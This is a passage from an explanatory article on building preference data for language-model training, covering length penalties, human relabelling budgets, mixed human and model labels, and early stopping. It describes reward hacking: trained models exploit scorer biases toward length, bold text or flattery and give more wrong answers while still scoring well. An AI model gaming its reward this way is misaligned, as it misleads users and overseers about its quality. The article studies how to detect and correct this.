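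The regression from an audit gives a starting value for $\alpha$. In the railway example, the length coefficient was 0.40 for the metric and 0.04 for the translators, an excess of 0.36. If one standard deviation of length is four words, $\alpha$ would be 0.09 per word. The margin of error on the translators' figure is wide, so the team should also try smaller and larger values.

Park and colleagues' derivation works for any feature that a program can measure. Replacing length with the number of list items, for example, would penalise lists. They tested only length, however, and warn that the method may not prevent exploitation of other features. A length penalty leaves the scorer's bias toward bold text or a flattering tone intact, and those may become the easiest ways to score well. The team therefore needs to repeat the regression on the new model's outputs, including the features it did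 not correct. Penalising a feature that people value also does harm. An $\alpha$ based on the metric's full 0.40 would penalise the small amount of length that translators may want.

### Where a small human budget helps

People could relabel the pairs on which scorers disagree, though these pairs are the least likely to reveal an error the scorers share. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing pairs by disagreement within an ensemble worked no better than choosing at random. Relabeling pairs whose winners scored unusually high also helps, because selecting for high scores concentrates a scorer's worst overestimates there, whether or not other scorers agree.

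People can correct many more labels in the same number of checks when they know which fault to look for. If the railway team's translators relabelled all 640 pairs in which exactly one translation had the wrong time, and erred as often as before, about 38 labels would still favour the wrong time, down from 371. This would take some 13 hours at the MT-Pref linguists' pace. Relabelling 640 pairs chosen at random from the 20,000 would cover only about 20 pairs with this fault.

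A language model can help find suspect labels, though it will miss some. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model reviewed its own annotations and people corrected the ones it flagged. When the number of corrections matched the model's error rate, the results still fell short because the model had missed some of its mistakes. Raising the human budget by 10% nearly closed the gap in four of six datasets. These were general annotation tasks, and a scorer that misses wrong times would be a poor critic of its own preference labels.

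When people label new comparisons, the choice of pairs also matters. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) got the best results under tight budgets by arranging outputs in a Swiss tournament, as in chess, and choosing the pairings expected to be most informative.

Other methods divide the labelling between people and models. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of labels and assigns pairs to people or models accordingly. They tested it on reward models and best-of-*n*, not DPO. The 2026 paper itself uses DPO, with human labels for selected comparisons and a model's stated probabilities for the rest, so a doubtful AI judgement need not be treated as certain.

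The largest of these projects, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), suggests that checking preference pairs matters more than collecting more of them. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to its starting data barely improved performance. Performance rose steadily when people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and an automatic procedure informed by their work filtered tens of millions more. Each human annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The comparison used reward models and did not hold spending constant, so a chat developer cannot use it to decide how to divide a fixed budget. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives the best division of a fixed budget, but between correct answers and human preferences, and for statistical estimates instead of model training.

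At $1 per human label and $0.01 per automatic one, $1,000 buys 1,000 human labels, 100,000 automatic ones, or 500 human and 50,000 automatic. If the scorer's errors are random, the formula from Aouad and colleagues implies that the all-automatic dataset could support a gain about 29% larger than the all-human one. But if the scorer prefers wordy outputs 60% of the time and people have no such preference, the all-automatic dataset has the full bias. Pooling the 500 human labels with the 50,000 automatic ones hardly helps, since the wordy output still wins 59.9% of the time. The human labels are more useful if the team uses them to measure the bias, correct a known fault or decide when to stop training.

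### Stopping by human judgement

Stopping training early addresses overoptimisation whatever its cause, provided that whoever judges the outputs can see the harm. The team saves the model at intervals and has people compare each saved version with the original on the same new inputs, without knowing which is which. It keeps the last version that brought a clear gain. The first comparison should come early because, in Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, plain DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of the first pass through the data, and its KL divergence and answer length kept rising after that.

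Small samples make the best version look better than it is. If ten saved versions are equally good and people make 300 comparisons for each, the highest win rate will on average be 4.4 percentage points too high. The team should therefore retest the winner on fresh inputs. To save money, an automatic judge unrelated to the scorer can narrow the field before people compare the versions, but this screen won't catch a fault that the judge and the scorer share.

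Stopping early also cannot remove faults the model learned before the peak. When Park and colleagues' plain DPO model reached its highest win rate, its answers were already almost twice as long as the original model's. The length-corrected model kept improving through two passes and finished ahead of the plain one, with answers about half as long. In Gans's example, the share of bad answers has more than tripled by the time acceptability peaks. The railway team's new model won its blind comparison despite writing more wrong times, so the team's stopping rule also needs a limit on the number of wrong times in several thousand outputs.
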